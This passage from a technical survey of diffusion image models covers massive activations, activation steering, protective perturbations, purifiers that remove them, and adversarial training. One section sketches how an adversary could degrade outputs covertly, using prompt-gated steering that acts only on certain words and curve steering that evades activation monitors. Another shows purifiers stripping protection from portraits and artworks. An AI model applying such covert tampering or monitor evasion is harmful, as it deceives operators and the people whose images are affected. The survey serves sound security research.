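Automatic scores were consistent with this. The altered picture scored higher than the original on fit to the prompt about half the time (46% by BLIP score and 51% by CLIP score). It scored higher on visual quality in only 2.8% of comparisons by HPSv2.1, which predicts human preferences, and 7.8% by LAION-Aesthetics, which predicts how attractive people find a picture. Neither quality score measures detail alone, so the conclusion that the loss is in detail also depends on looking at the pictures.

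As a control, the team zeroed the same number of randomly chosen other channels. Example pictures show almost no change.

A July 2026 paper from largely the same group, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, adds scores for random channels, although in a different use. The method runs the denoiser normally to get an estimate $D$, runs it again with the massive channels suppressed to get a worse estimate $\tilde D$, and then moves away from the worse one:

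$$\hat D = D + w\,(D-\tilde D).$$

On SD3 without the usual strengthening of the prompt, this raised the HPSv2.1 score from 21.8 to 28.7. Suppressing random channels instead raised it only to 23.4. The massive channels therefore affect quality more than random channels do.

The same technique also improved the fit to the prompt, raising the BLIP score from 66.7 to 76.5. This seems to conflict with the view that massive activations affect only detail. However, the gain disappeared when the team also strengthened the prompt's influence in the usual way, so the higher score may only mean that sharper objects are easier to recognise.

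The controls zero the same number of channels but don't match the size of the disturbance. If SD3's massive channel is at 150 and the other 1,535 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation over all channels is about 4, and LayerNorm divides every channel by it. Zeroing the massive channel lowers that standard deviation to about 1, so the other channels enter the next block's computation about four times as large as usual. Zeroing an ordinary channel hardly changes the standard deviation.

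The lost texture may therefore come from unfamiliar values in the other channels rather than from information missing in the massive channel. Setting that channel to its usual average instead of zero would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the channel's variation across the picture but keep the divisor nearly the same.

An activation can be large without having much effect on the picture. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) examined what one block of FLUX.1 adds to each position in the picture. At a few positions, the addition was 120 to 160 times as large as at the median position. Removing it at the 1% of positions where it was largest left the pictures visually unchanged, while removing it at all positions erased the attribute the prompt had asked for, such as curly hair.

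### Detail or content?

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues came to a different conclusion about massive activations in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (May 2026). They argue that the channels with these activations carry the content of the picture, and that copying them from one generation to another transfers that content.

They studied the generators FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. In each block, they ranked the channels by the absolute value of their average over all tokens and called the top $k$ massive. Zeroing these channels in every block and at every denoising step sharply reduced picture quality and fit to the prompt. Zeroing the $k$ lowest-ranked channels had little effect, but this is a weak control because the averages of those channels are already close to zero.

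Zeroing the top channels in the text tokens reduced the fit to the prompt about as much as zeroing them in the image tokens. However, zeroing them in the image tokens produced less plausible pictures with more unnatural artefacts.

The large channels also indicate where the subject is. Turri and colleagues sorted the image tokens into two groups by their values in the top 12 channels. In the best block of FLUX.2-klein, the groups overlapped with the subject and background by about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.2 for the lowest-ranked channels. They note that the masks formed by these groups cannot distinguish one object from another.

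The main evidence for content comes from transplanting activations between two generations. These generations, called the source and the target, start from the same noise but have different prompts. In the middle third of the blocks, the method overwrites 1,024 of the target's channels with the source's, only at the positions of the source's subject. The table gives scaled CLIP scores for how well the resulting pictures match the source prompt. Pictures nearly identical to the target get a score of about 37.

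| Generator | Random channels | Lowest-ranked channels | Top channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 50 | 57 | 63 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57 | 52 | 69 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 61 | 63 | 65 |
| Qwen-Image | 40 | 38 | 67 |
| SANA1.5 | 73 | 73 | 75 |

On Qwen-Image, only the top channels transferred content, but on FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, any set of 1,024 channels did almost as well as the top ones. The random sets are an imperfect control because they contain some of the top channels (about a third of them in FLUX.1, which has 3,072 channels in total). But the lowest-ranked set in FLUX.1, which contains none of the top channels, also transferred content. In most of these generators, content is apparently spread over many channels.

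Transplanting the top channels at all positions, instead of only the subject's, made FLUX.1-schnell produce almost exactly the source picture, with a CLIP image similarity of 98%. Averaging all channels of the two generations in the same blocks had the same effect. This suggests that the middle blocks largely determine the content, but it doesn't show that the massive channels play a special role.

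Most of the disagreement comes from different interventions. Gan and colleagues removed one channel in one block of SD3, while Turri and colleagues replaced 1,024 channels in many blocks of other models. Many of those 1,024 channels are far less extreme than SD3's channel 810. Transplanting fewer channels left the picture closer to the target, which fits the view that the few largest channels carry little content by themselves.

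Removing channels and replacing them also test different things. If several channels contain the same information about where a dog is, deleting one loses no information, because later blocks can use the others. But overwriting a third of the channels with a consistent set from another picture can still change the dog into something else.

A massive activation that stays near 150 for every prompt can still carry some information about the picture. For example, it could be slightly higher on the subject than on the background while its average stays the same. Both groups found that the large channels vary across the picture in patterns like this.

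The general claim that massive activations have almost no influence on content remains in dispute. Zeroing only channels 154 and 1446 in every block of FLUX.1, and then transplanting only those two, would test the claim much more directly.

### Adding a direction

Activation steering leaves the existing activations in place and adds something to them:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a direction associated with some concept and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on pairs of prompts with and without the concept and average the differences in its activations. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

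A small shift may keep activations within the range that later layers received in training, but the shift grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so a large enough $\alpha$ pushes them out of that range. The shift also affects every picture, including those unrelated to the concept.

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) tested this second problem on DMD2, a U-Net that generates a picture in one step. They chose six concepts, such as bananas and castles, and tried to steer the model towards blurry pictures only when the prompt mentioned the concept. Blur was a harmless stand-in for suppressing unwanted content. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, ordinary steering blurred pictures unrelated to the concept as much as related ones.

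Their remedy multiplies the shift by a gate $g(h)$ between 0 and 1:

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v.$$

The gate is a simple classifier for each layer, trained on the activations from 32 prompts that mention the concept and 32 that don't. With the gate, blurring increased mainly in the related pictures, while unrelated ones stayed much closer to their unsteered versions. The gate worked less well within a picture, where the steering usually blurred the whole scene instead of just the banana. Because blur was the goal, only the unrelated pictures show how much unintended damage the steering did.

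A fixed $\alpha$ also has a different effect from layer to layer, because activations differ in size. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, therefore scale the shift to the length of the current activations:

$$h' = h + w\,\|h\|\,v, \qquad \|v\| = 1.$$

With $w = 0.1$, the shift is always a tenth as long as the activations. They learn $v$ from noisy versions of labelled photos by finding the directions that best separate the wanted class from the rest. The direction stays similar at low and intermediate noise levels but not at high ones, so they don't steer at high noise.

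In a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, this steering produced the requested class 94.8% of the time, with an FID of 40.3. The complete method adds a correction in pixel space at high noise levels, which raised the rate to 96.6% and the FID to 41.4.

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the pixel correction alone. Raising it from 3 to 8 increased the success rate from 62% to 80% but worsened the FID from 99 to 120. This trade-off is expected, but because it comes from changing pixels, it provides little evidence about how activation steering behaves at high strength.

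On SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, adding activation steering to the pixel correction raised the success rate from 12.9% to 61.3% and improved the FID from 221 to 152. Steering can therefore improve images as well as damage them, although an FID of 152 is still poor.

In transformers with massive activations, scaling a shift by the token's length could considerably understate the disturbance if $v$ lies mainly in the ordinary channels. In the SD3 example above, the token's length is about 155, but only 39 without the massive channel. A shift of 10% of the total length is then 15.5, or 40% of the token's length in the ordinary channels.

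*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off in audio models over a range of strengths $\alpha$. It plots how strongly a musical concept appears against how much of the original audio is preserved, and compares methods by the area under this curve.

### Following a curve

Increasing $\alpha$ moves the activations along a straight line, but the activations for a gradual change may lie on a curve. Suppose the activations for straight hair are at (1, 0), those for coily hair are at (0, 1), and all the natural ones in between lie on the arc of the unit circle connecting them. The midpoint of the straight line is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the origin instead of 1. The natural midpoint is (0.71, 0.71). Averaging two arrays of starting noise causes the same problem.

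In October 2026, Butt and colleagues tested whether FLUX.1's activations follow such curves. They chose ten concepts with five ordered attributes each, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. For each random seed, they generated one image per attribute from the same starting noise, changing only the attribute in the prompt. They recorded what block 18, the last double-stream block, added to the activations.

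The intermediate attributes didn't lie on the line between the two extremes. On a scale from 0 (exactly on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it), their deviation was above 0.4 in every case and usually above 0.7. According to the paper, a deviation of 0.7 means that at most 30% of the shift is along the line. If the measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name "residual norm" suggests, the share is $\sqrt{1-0.7^2} \approx 71\%$. The deviation is still large, but a straight direction is then a better approximation than the 30% figure suggests.

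Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve to all five attributes. One function $e$ takes an activation $x$ and outputs its position along the curve, a single number. Another function $\gamma$ turns a position back into a point in activation space. Both are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build complicated functions from learned functions of one variable. Training adjusts them so that, for every pair of attributes $i$ and $j$,

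$$\gamma(e(x_j)) - \gamma(e(x_i)) \approx x_j - x_i,$$

with a penalty if the positions are in the wrong order. To steer, the method moves a distance $\alpha$ along the curve and adds the resulting difference:

$$x' = x + \gamma(e(x)+\alpha) - \gamma(e(x)).$$

If the curve is a straight line, $\gamma(z) = c + zw$, the difference is always $\alpha w$, which is ordinary steering. If the curve bends, the direction of the difference depends on where the activation already is.

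The team fitted the curves on FLUX.1-schnell with one denoising step and reused them unchanged with four steps and on FLUX.1-dev. The table compares the curve with a straight direction, with scores averaged over the concepts. Directional CLIP measures whether the picture changed as the new prompt describes, and higher is better. FID compares the steered pictures with those the model generates when the prompt names the attribute.

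| Generator | Directional CLIP, straight | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, straight | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, one step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, four steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

The average LPIPS distance from the unsteered picture also fell on FLUX.1-dev, from 0.212 to 0.177, so the curve produced more of the intended change while altering the picture less overall.

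LPIPS is hard to interpret for single attributes, though, because steering that leaves the image unchanged gets a perfect score. When the team steered a caterpillar towards a butterfly on one-step FLUX.1-schnell, steering in a straight direction gave an LPIPS of 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the curve. But the straight direction's directional CLIP was only 0.01, so it had hardly produced a butterfly.

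### Did the straight direction leave the natural distribution?

Butt and colleagues take the FID gap as evidence that moving activations in a straight line can produce some attributes only by pushing the image out of the natural distribution. "Natural" here means similar to what FLUX.1 generates from a direct prompt, since the comparison uses no real photos.

The FID could also rise even if every picture looked natural. In the published examples, straight steering often kept the first attribute for a while and then jumped to the last one. This could produce a set with plenty of straight and coily hair but little wavy hair, which would differ from the reference set.

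Results for individual attributes give stronger support. On one-step FLUX.1-schnell, the team steered sunny scenes towards a black storm. Steering along the straight direction changed the picture more than steering along the curve (LPIPS 0.74 against 0.54). But the result was less similar to the picture from a direct storm prompt (CLIP similarity 0.72 against 0.93), so the extra change evidently went in the wrong direction.

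The problem grew when the team fitted both methods to only the first three attributes and then used them to steer to the other two. The FID was 89 for the straight direction and 62 for the curve. For hair, the straight direction overshot and produced visible artefacts, while the curve still produced curly and coily hair, although it had not been fitted to either.

Some concepts don't need a curve, such as human age, where the attributes lie close to a line and the straight direction still reached old age, although less gradually. The curve is also only an approximation. On one-step FLUX.1-schnell, it left 47% of the variation in how activations moved between attributes unexplained, compared with 62% for the straight line.

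### What an adversary could do with this access

An adversary who controls the running model can easily ruin every picture, for instance by replacing the activations with noise. Damage that the operator doesn't notice is a more serious threat.

Zeroing SD3's massive channel in one block, for example, removes fine detail but hardly affects how well the picture matches the prompt, so an operator who monitors only CLIP scores would probably miss it. The damage would show up in a score that predicts human preferences. Tampering with the large channels in the text tokens might be harder to spot by eye, because the pictures still look fairly plausible even though they follow the prompt less well.

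Gated steering could make the tampering even harder to detect. A model that blurs pictures only when the prompt mentions bananas would pass almost any test whose prompts don't mention them. The gate in the experiments was imperfect, but it required only 64 example prompts and no change to the model's original weights.

An adversary could also steer activations along a curve to keep them closer to those that occur naturally. This would make the steering harder to detect with a monitor for unusual activations, particularly if the steered picture resembles one the model could have generated from an ordinary prompt.

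These experiments probably overestimate how large a disturbance is needed to ruin a picture. They zeroed channels chosen by size or at random, and steered activations in directions meant to produce sensible pictures, rather than searching for the most damaging shift. A gradient search like the one used on BigGAN might find shifts that do more harm than zeroing a channel.

Someone protecting a photo would have to find pixel changes that have a similar effect. Massive activations look like a difficult target because their size depends mainly on the timestep, which a photo doesn't affect, and prompts barely change it. The middle blocks are more promising because they determine much of the content, and DeContext worked best on FLUX Kontext when it attacked blocks there.

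## Removing perturbations before editing

A perturbed photo is rarely edited as its owner published it. Websites compress it, editors shrink it, and some people process it to remove the perturbation, which is called purification.

A company that runs an image editor can purify every upload so that attackers can't break the output with altered photos. But people can also use purification to remove the protective perturbations from a stranger's portrait before editing it, or from a painter's work before imitating its style. Better purifiers therefore make editors safer but also make protective perturbations less effective.

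Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlurGuard* that anyone removing a protective perturbation also has the advantage of acting second. When developers used purifiers to defend classifiers, attackers could study a purifier and then compute a perturbation that got past it. Someone protecting an image has to compute the perturbation first, and it must withstand purifiers that may not exist yet.

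### How adding noise removes a perturbation

DiffPure (2022) was originally a defence for classifiers. Like SDEdit, it adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, but the aim is to get the same picture back.

An ideal denoiser combines the noisy picture with what it has learned about natural ones. Consider a single pattern of pixel changes, whose strength varies across natural photos with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. If that variation is Gaussian and the added noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of the pattern's strength from a noisy measurement $y$ is

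$$\hat a = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,y.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the denoiser keeps 99% of a broad change from light to dark with $s = 1$, but only 1% of a fine, irregular pattern with $s = 0.01$. A perturbation tuned to one model's gradients usually contains many such patterns, so the denoiser removes most of it but keeps the scene.

Real detail that looks like noise, such as freckles or brush strokes, can disappear in the same way. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

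Kim and colleagues describe an ideal purifier as one that searches near the received picture $\hat x$ for the most probable natural picture:

$$\text{purify}(\hat x) = \arg\max_{d(y,\hat x)\le\varepsilon}\; \log p(y).$$

The distance $d$ keeps the result close to $\hat x$. If the original photo is more probable than the protected one, it is a better solution to this search, and the purifier may recover it. To withstand an ideal purifier, the protected photo must therefore look at least as natural as the original, which is a stricter requirement than the perturbation being hard to see.

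### Purifiers with and without an encoder

In *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) adapted DiffPure to larger pictures. Their method, GrIDPure, divides a picture into overlapping patches, adds a little noise to each patch, denoises it, and averages the overlaps. It repeats this several times because many light rounds preserve the picture's structure better than one heavy round.

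They also tried removing the perturbations with ordinary image processing. Stable Diffusion generated pictures with an FID of 120 when fine-tuned on unprotected faces and 425 when fine-tuned on faces protected by AdvDM. Compressing the protected photos as JPEGs lowered the FID to 130, and blurring them lowered it to 119. The team then computed perturbations to work on average across several random transformations, a standard remedy called expectation over transformation. This barely strengthened the protection, raising the FID to 137 after compression and 126 after blurring.

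Xue and Chen compared purifiers in 2024 on photos that AdvDM had protected with a budget of 16/255. They then edited the purified photos:

| Photos given to the editor | FID of the edits |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 166 |
| Protected, not purified | 297 |
| Protected, JPEG compression | 296 |
| Protected, latent diffusion purifier | 300 |
| Protected, smoothing filter | 243 |
| Protected, cropped and enlarged | 210 |
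| Protected, GrIDPure | 200 |
| Protected, pixel-space purifier | 161 |

The pixel-space purifier, PDM-Pure, uses DeepFloyd IF, which was trained on 1.2 billion captioned images. GrIDPure uses Guided Diffusion, which was trained only on ImageNet, and Xue and Chen attribute GrIDPure's higher FID to this weaker model. With about 400 images, a five-point difference can easily arise by chance, so the score of 161 doesn't mean that purified photos are better than untouched ones.

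The latent purifier fails because the photo has to pass through its encoder first. Xue and Chen note that perturbations transfer well between latent diffusion models, so they distort this encoder's output much as they distort the editor's. The denoiser then treats the damage in the latent as part of the picture and preserves it. For photos protected with PhotoGuard's encoder attack, the latent purifier raised the FID from 375 to 385, while GrIDPure lowered it to 220. Pixel-space purifiers add noise before any network has processed the photo, and their denoisers resist most known attacks.

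JPEG compression had almost no effect in this test, although it nearly removed AdvDM's protection in a 2023 experiment. That experiment measured fine-tuning rather than editing, and may also have used a different compression strength.

### Purifying with a different model

A protective perturbation can work well on the model used to compute it but fail on others. A perturbation that fails to fool a classifier stays in the picture and can still fool the original model. But a generative model that the perturbation doesn't disrupt redraws the picture, often without the perturbation. Someone can then edit the new picture with any editor, including the one the perturbation was meant to disrupt.

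In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (March 2026), Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested two purifiers that remove protective perturbations from a photo before it is edited. EditorClean uses a FLUX diffusion transformer fine-tuned to redraw noisy pictures without the noise. VAE-Trans retrains only Stable Diffusion's encoder, so that a noisy photo gives nearly the same latent as its clean version. Both were trained on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with artificial noise, and neither was trained on protected photos.

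The team computed perturbations on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter with a budget of 16/255, then used the same inpainter for 2,100 edits. The FIDs compare these edits with edits of the original photos:

| Protection | Not purified | JPEG | GrIDPure | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 37.6 | 36.4 | 27.9 | 21.1 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 47.4 | 38.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
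| AdvDM | 60.4 | 49.8 | 41.9 | 39.6 | 24.5 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 37.4 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 0 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 19.3 |

The last row shows how much each purifier changes the edits of unprotected photos. GrIDPure scored about the same with and without protection, so it removed nearly all of the protection and caused most of the remaining difference itself. EditorClean changed the edits of unprotected photos less but left more of PhotoGuard's perturbation. Adding more noise before redrawing lowered EditorClean's FID on PhotoGuard-protected photos from 33.9 to 26.0.

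This also casts doubt on Zhao, Zhai and colleagues' explanation for EditorClean's lead, which they attribute partly to GrIDPure using a model from the same family as the editor. Xue and Chen describe GrIDPure as using a pixel-space model, which isn't part of the Stable Diffusion family. A simpler explanation is that EditorClean redraws photos more accurately.

EditorClean's success also shows that a purifier can work with an encoder, as long as the perturbation doesn't distort that encoder's output. IMPRESS, an older purifier, searches for a picture that a latent diffusion autoencoder reproduces consistently. It made the edits worse for five of the six protections in the study. The paper attributes this to excessive noise and repeated encoding, but IMPRESS changed the edits of unprotected photos only slightly, with an FID of 16.9. More likely, the perturbations also distorted the output of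 the autoencoder it relied on.

The purifier can work even when it has the same type of architecture as the editor. The team recomputed three of the protections on Step1X-Edit, which is a diffusion transformer like EditorClean, and EditorClean lowered the FIDs from 118–126 to 52–57.

EditorClean also removed the protection from artworks. The team used works by three artists, protected with perturbations of 8/255, to teach Stable Diffusion their styles. A classifier recognised the intended style in at most 17% of the resulting pictures. After EditorClean processed the works, the classifier recognised the style in at least 98% of pictures, about the same as for unprotected works.

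A purpose-built purifier may be unnecessary. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …* that ordinary image-to-image models removed protection better than specialised purifiers in eight case studies covering six protection methods. JPEG compression can also be enough when the perturbation is faint. With DiffusionGuard at 8/255, JPEG gave an FID of 18.8, slightly better than EditorClean's 20.0, because JPEG changed the photo less.

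### Shrinking the photo

Protection can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. People often share photos of 10 to 30 megapixels, and editors shrink them to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels before encoding them. Guo, Lin and colleagues studied this step in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (October 2026).

Shrinking a photo averages neighbouring pixels, so small increases and decreases cancel out. If a perturbation is as irregular as white noise and each side of the photo shrinks by a factor $s$, $1/s^2$ of the perturbation's energy survives. For a 12-megapixel photo, $s$ ranges from about 1.7 to 7.1, depending on the editor, so about 2% to 35% of the energy survives.

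One alternative is to compute the perturbation on a shrunken copy and enlarge it, but this works well only for editors that use a similar size. For one encoder attack computed at one megapixel, the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and original photos was 0.189 when the editor halved each side of the photo and 0.077 when it shrank each side eightfold. Averaging over random sizes covers a wider range but protects less well at the smallest and largest sizes.

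SRIM, the method in this paper, instead concentrates on the size at which the protection is currently weakest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_s\; \frac{\|\mathcal{E}(R_s(x+\delta))-\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\|_2}{\|\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\|_2}.$$

Here $R_s$ shrinks the photo and $\mathcal{E}$ is the editor's encoder. Testing every size at every step would be slow, so SRIM tests one size per step, choosing weakly protected sizes more often.

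The team tested 160 photos with two instructions and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the LPIPS distance at the size where each protection was weakest. The best earlier method was Mist, which combines an attack on the encoder with one on the denoiser in its original form.

| Editor | Mist, averaged over sizes | SRIM's objective, averaged over sizes | SRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein 4B | 0.192 | 0.382 | 0.463 |
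| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 0.184 | 0.367 | 0.450 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.166 | 0.319 | 0.386 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.269 |

On the FLUX.2 editors, SRIM's worst-case disruption is 2.3 to 2.4 times that of Mist. Focusing on the weakest size explains only part of this gain. On the 4B editor, about 70% of it comes from SRIM's untargeted objective, which pushes the latent away from its original value. The three FLUX.2 editors share the encoder used to compute the perturbations, so the results show resistance to resizing but not transfer to an unfamiliar encoder.

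At the same budget, SRIM's perturbations are more visible than Mist's in photos shrunk to one megapixel, with LPIPS distances from the original of 0.207 for SRIM and 0.153 for Mist. This makes sense, because a perturbation that survives shrinking stays in the smaller picture that people look at. But when Guo, Lin and colleagues made the perturbations equally visible, SRIM still disrupted edits about twice as much as the best earlier method.

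Perturbations also survive resizing more easily than purification. In a smaller test on FLUX.2-klein, JPEG compression reduced SRIM's worst-case disruption from 0.398 to 0.150, and adding noise at the stronger setting before compression reduced it to 0.077. Passing the photo through the FLUX.2 autoencoder had no effect, which fits the failure of the latent purifier. The tests did not include a diffusion purifier such as GrIDPure.

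### Perturbations built to survive purification

Kim and colleagues' BlurGuard makes perturbations look more natural. In natural photos, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so fine patterns are much weaker than broad ones. Existing perturbations add too much fine detail, which makes them easy to remove even when people can't see them.

BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation, using a different strength for each region of the photo, such as the sky or a face. It adjusts the blur to reduce

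$$L_{\text{freq}} = \max_b \left|\log\frac{P_b(\hat x)}{P_b(x)}\right|,$$

where $P_b$ is the average power in frequency band $b$, $x$ the original photo and $\hat x$ the protected one. The loss is zero when the two photos have the same power in every band.

Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard against several purifiers and scored each photo using only the purifier that weakened its protection most. This is a demanding test, because a real user can try several purifiers and keep the best result. BlurGuard retained up to 93% of its effect on FID, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

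A normal frequency spectrum doesn't make a photo natural, though, because it measures the strength of patterns but not their arrangement. Similarly, sorted starting noise can pass a histogram test because a histogram ignores the order of the values. A purifier with a better model of natural photos could still detect the perturbation.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues instead attacked the purifier. Their method, AntiPure, makes the purifier produce a flawed picture, so that a model fine-tuned on the result learns the flaws. It does not try to preserve a perturbation through purification, because the purifier's random noise changes the photo more than the perturbation does.

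Purifiers are difficult targets. They have no encoder to exploit, and they don't learn from protected photos, so those photos can't corrupt their weights. They also add only a little noise, which leaves the layout of the picture fixed and gives an attack only the fine detail to change. AntiPure therefore encourages the denoiser to produce excess fine detail. It also looks for photos on which the denoiser gives similar noise estimates at the correct step $t$ and a wrong step $t_{\text{err}}$, by maximising

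$$-\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t_{\text{err}})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|_2^2.$$

A denoiser that responds in the same way at different steps is less able to remove the right amount of noise.

The team purified protected portraits with GrIDPure, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them, and generated new pictures of each person. Anti-DreamBooth, the strongest older method in this test, attacks the fine-tuning process. In the table, a higher FID and a lower face similarity mean stronger protection:

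| Purification iterations | Anti-DreamBooth, FID | AntiPure, FID | Anti-DreamBooth, face similarity | AntiPure, face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 54 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 85 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 81 | 69 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 77 | 78 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Each further round of purification weakens Anti-DreamBooth, as measured by FID, but strengthens AntiPure, because AntiPure's damage comes from the purifier. However, someone purifying the photos could stop after ten iterations. Some of the damage may also come from GrIDPure itself, which spoiled edits of unprotected photos in the 2026 comparison.

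Even after 40 iterations, AntiPure mostly adds artefacts and hides little of the person's identity. Face similarity was 0.69 without protection or purification. Yang and colleagues argue that the artefacts help people recognise the pictures as fake, which is a more modest goal than preventing imitation. AntiPure needs full access to the purifier. The team presents it as a diagnostic method that complements other protections.

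### Tests on production editors

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues also gave photos protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 to several widely used editors, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Seedream. Without a separate purification step, all of them edited the photos about as well as unprotected ones. The evidence is example pictures rather than scores.

*MIRAGE* provides numbers from June 2026. Its authors computed existing types of perturbation on FLUX.2-klein, a much newer editor than Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255. They then submitted 148 protected photos to three production editors. A vision-language model judged whether each edit had failed, for example because a portrait no longer showed the same person or because the editor hadn't followed the instruction:

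| Perturbation | Grok Imagine | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 2.0% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 2.0% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| BlurGuard | 2.0% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| TDAE | 7.4% | 12.2% | 14.2% |

TDAE adds a term to PhotoGuard's objective that should help perturbations transfer, and it did slightly better than the others. A rate of 2.0% is three photos out of 148, and even these low rates may overstate the protection, because editors sometimes fail on untouched photos too and the comparison doesn't report how often.

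In the published examples, the same protected photos did disrupt edits by FLUX.2-klein, the model used to compute the perturbations, but the effect did not transfer to the production editors. Those editors may use different encoders, or their preprocessing may have weakened the perturbations. Extreme shrinking is a less likely cause, because the photos were at most 1024 × 1024 pixels.

The low rates don't show that the production editors are robust. Testing robustness would require computing perturbations with an editor's own gradients, including those of any purification step, and only the companies can readily do this. A transfer test alone can overstate robustness. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, withstood perturbations computed on version 2.1 but not those computed on version 1.5 itself.

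## Training encoders and generators to tolerate perturbation

Developers can train the encoder, denoiser or decoder so that a perturbation does less damage, instead of purifying each photo. The usual method for classifiers is adversarial training, which searches for a small change that misleads the classifier, then adjusts the weights so that the label stays correct.

### Why a denoiser's output has to change

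Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) argue in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* that the adversarial training used for classifiers fails for diffusion models. A classifier should give the same output for the original and the altered photo, a property called invariance. A denoiser estimates the noise in its input, so if a perturbation adds to the noise, the estimate has to rise by the same amount, a property called equivariance.

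If a pixel has the value 0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, adding noise of 1 gives the denoiser an input of $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$. A perturbation that raises the noise to 1.5 raises the input to 1.3. If the denoiser then predicts noise of 1.5, the recovered pixel is $(1.3 - 0.6 \times 1.5)/0.8 = 0.5$, which is correct. If it still predicts 1, the recovered pixel is $(1.3 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.875$, because the extra noise remains in the image.

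So the noise estimate has to change for the estimate of the clean picture to stay the same. A denoiser that outputs the clean picture directly would need invariance, like a classifier.

The training objective adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2+\lambda_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\delta},t)-[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta]\big\|^2,$$

where $x_t^{\delta}$ is the noisy picture with $\epsilon+\delta$ in place of $\epsilon$, and $\lambda_t$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find $\delta$, the method starts from a random perturbation and takes one gradient step towards the largest change in the denoiser's output. The limit on the shift in the noisy picture tightens as the picture gets cleaner.

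When the team trained for invariance instead, by leaving out the $+\delta$, the FID on CIFAR-10 was 356.9, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training.

The penalty cannot reach zero everywhere. A chain of small shifts can connect any two inputs, so if no small shift changed the estimate of the clean picture, the denoiser would give the same estimate for every input. Training is therefore a compromise, and some loss of detail and variety is likely.

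### Corrupted training data and direct attacks

The team expanded the work in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (2026). One set of experiments added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training pictures and tested whether the model learned to draw the noise too. Each pair in the table gives the FID for ordinary training, then for adversarial training, always measured against clean pictures:

| Training pictures | Clean | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
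|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 / 28.7 | 58.1 / 24.7 | 102.7 / 24.8 |
| CelebA faces | 3.5 / 19.8 | 54.9 / 14.5 | 96.0 / 16.5 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 9.9 / 57.1 | 53.8 / 44.1 | 95.9 / 44.3 |

Adversarial training helped whenever the data were noisy, especially for faces. On clean data it raised the FID four- to sixfold, although the paper calls the increase slight. Adversarially trained models produced smoother pictures with less background clutter. They scored better after training on noisy data than on clean data, perhaps because the noise offset some of the smoothing.

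Training with random perturbations takes less computation but worked much less well. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.1 gave an FID of 79.2, which is worse than ordinary training, although the paper describes the result as far below the baselines. Noise of 0.2 gave an FID of 68.0, which is better than ordinary training.

Tolerating noisy training data is not the same as withstanding an attacker, so Briglia and colleagues also attacked the models during generation. Between denoising steps, they altered the noisy picture to push the next step's result as far as possible from its normal value, using gradients from the model under attack. No value could change by more than the standard deviation of the noise at that step. The table gives the FID for ordinary training, then for adversarial training:

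| Attack | 250 of 1,000 steps attacked | 500 steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.8 / 19.3 | 131.7 / 52.0 | 243.4 / 127.7 |
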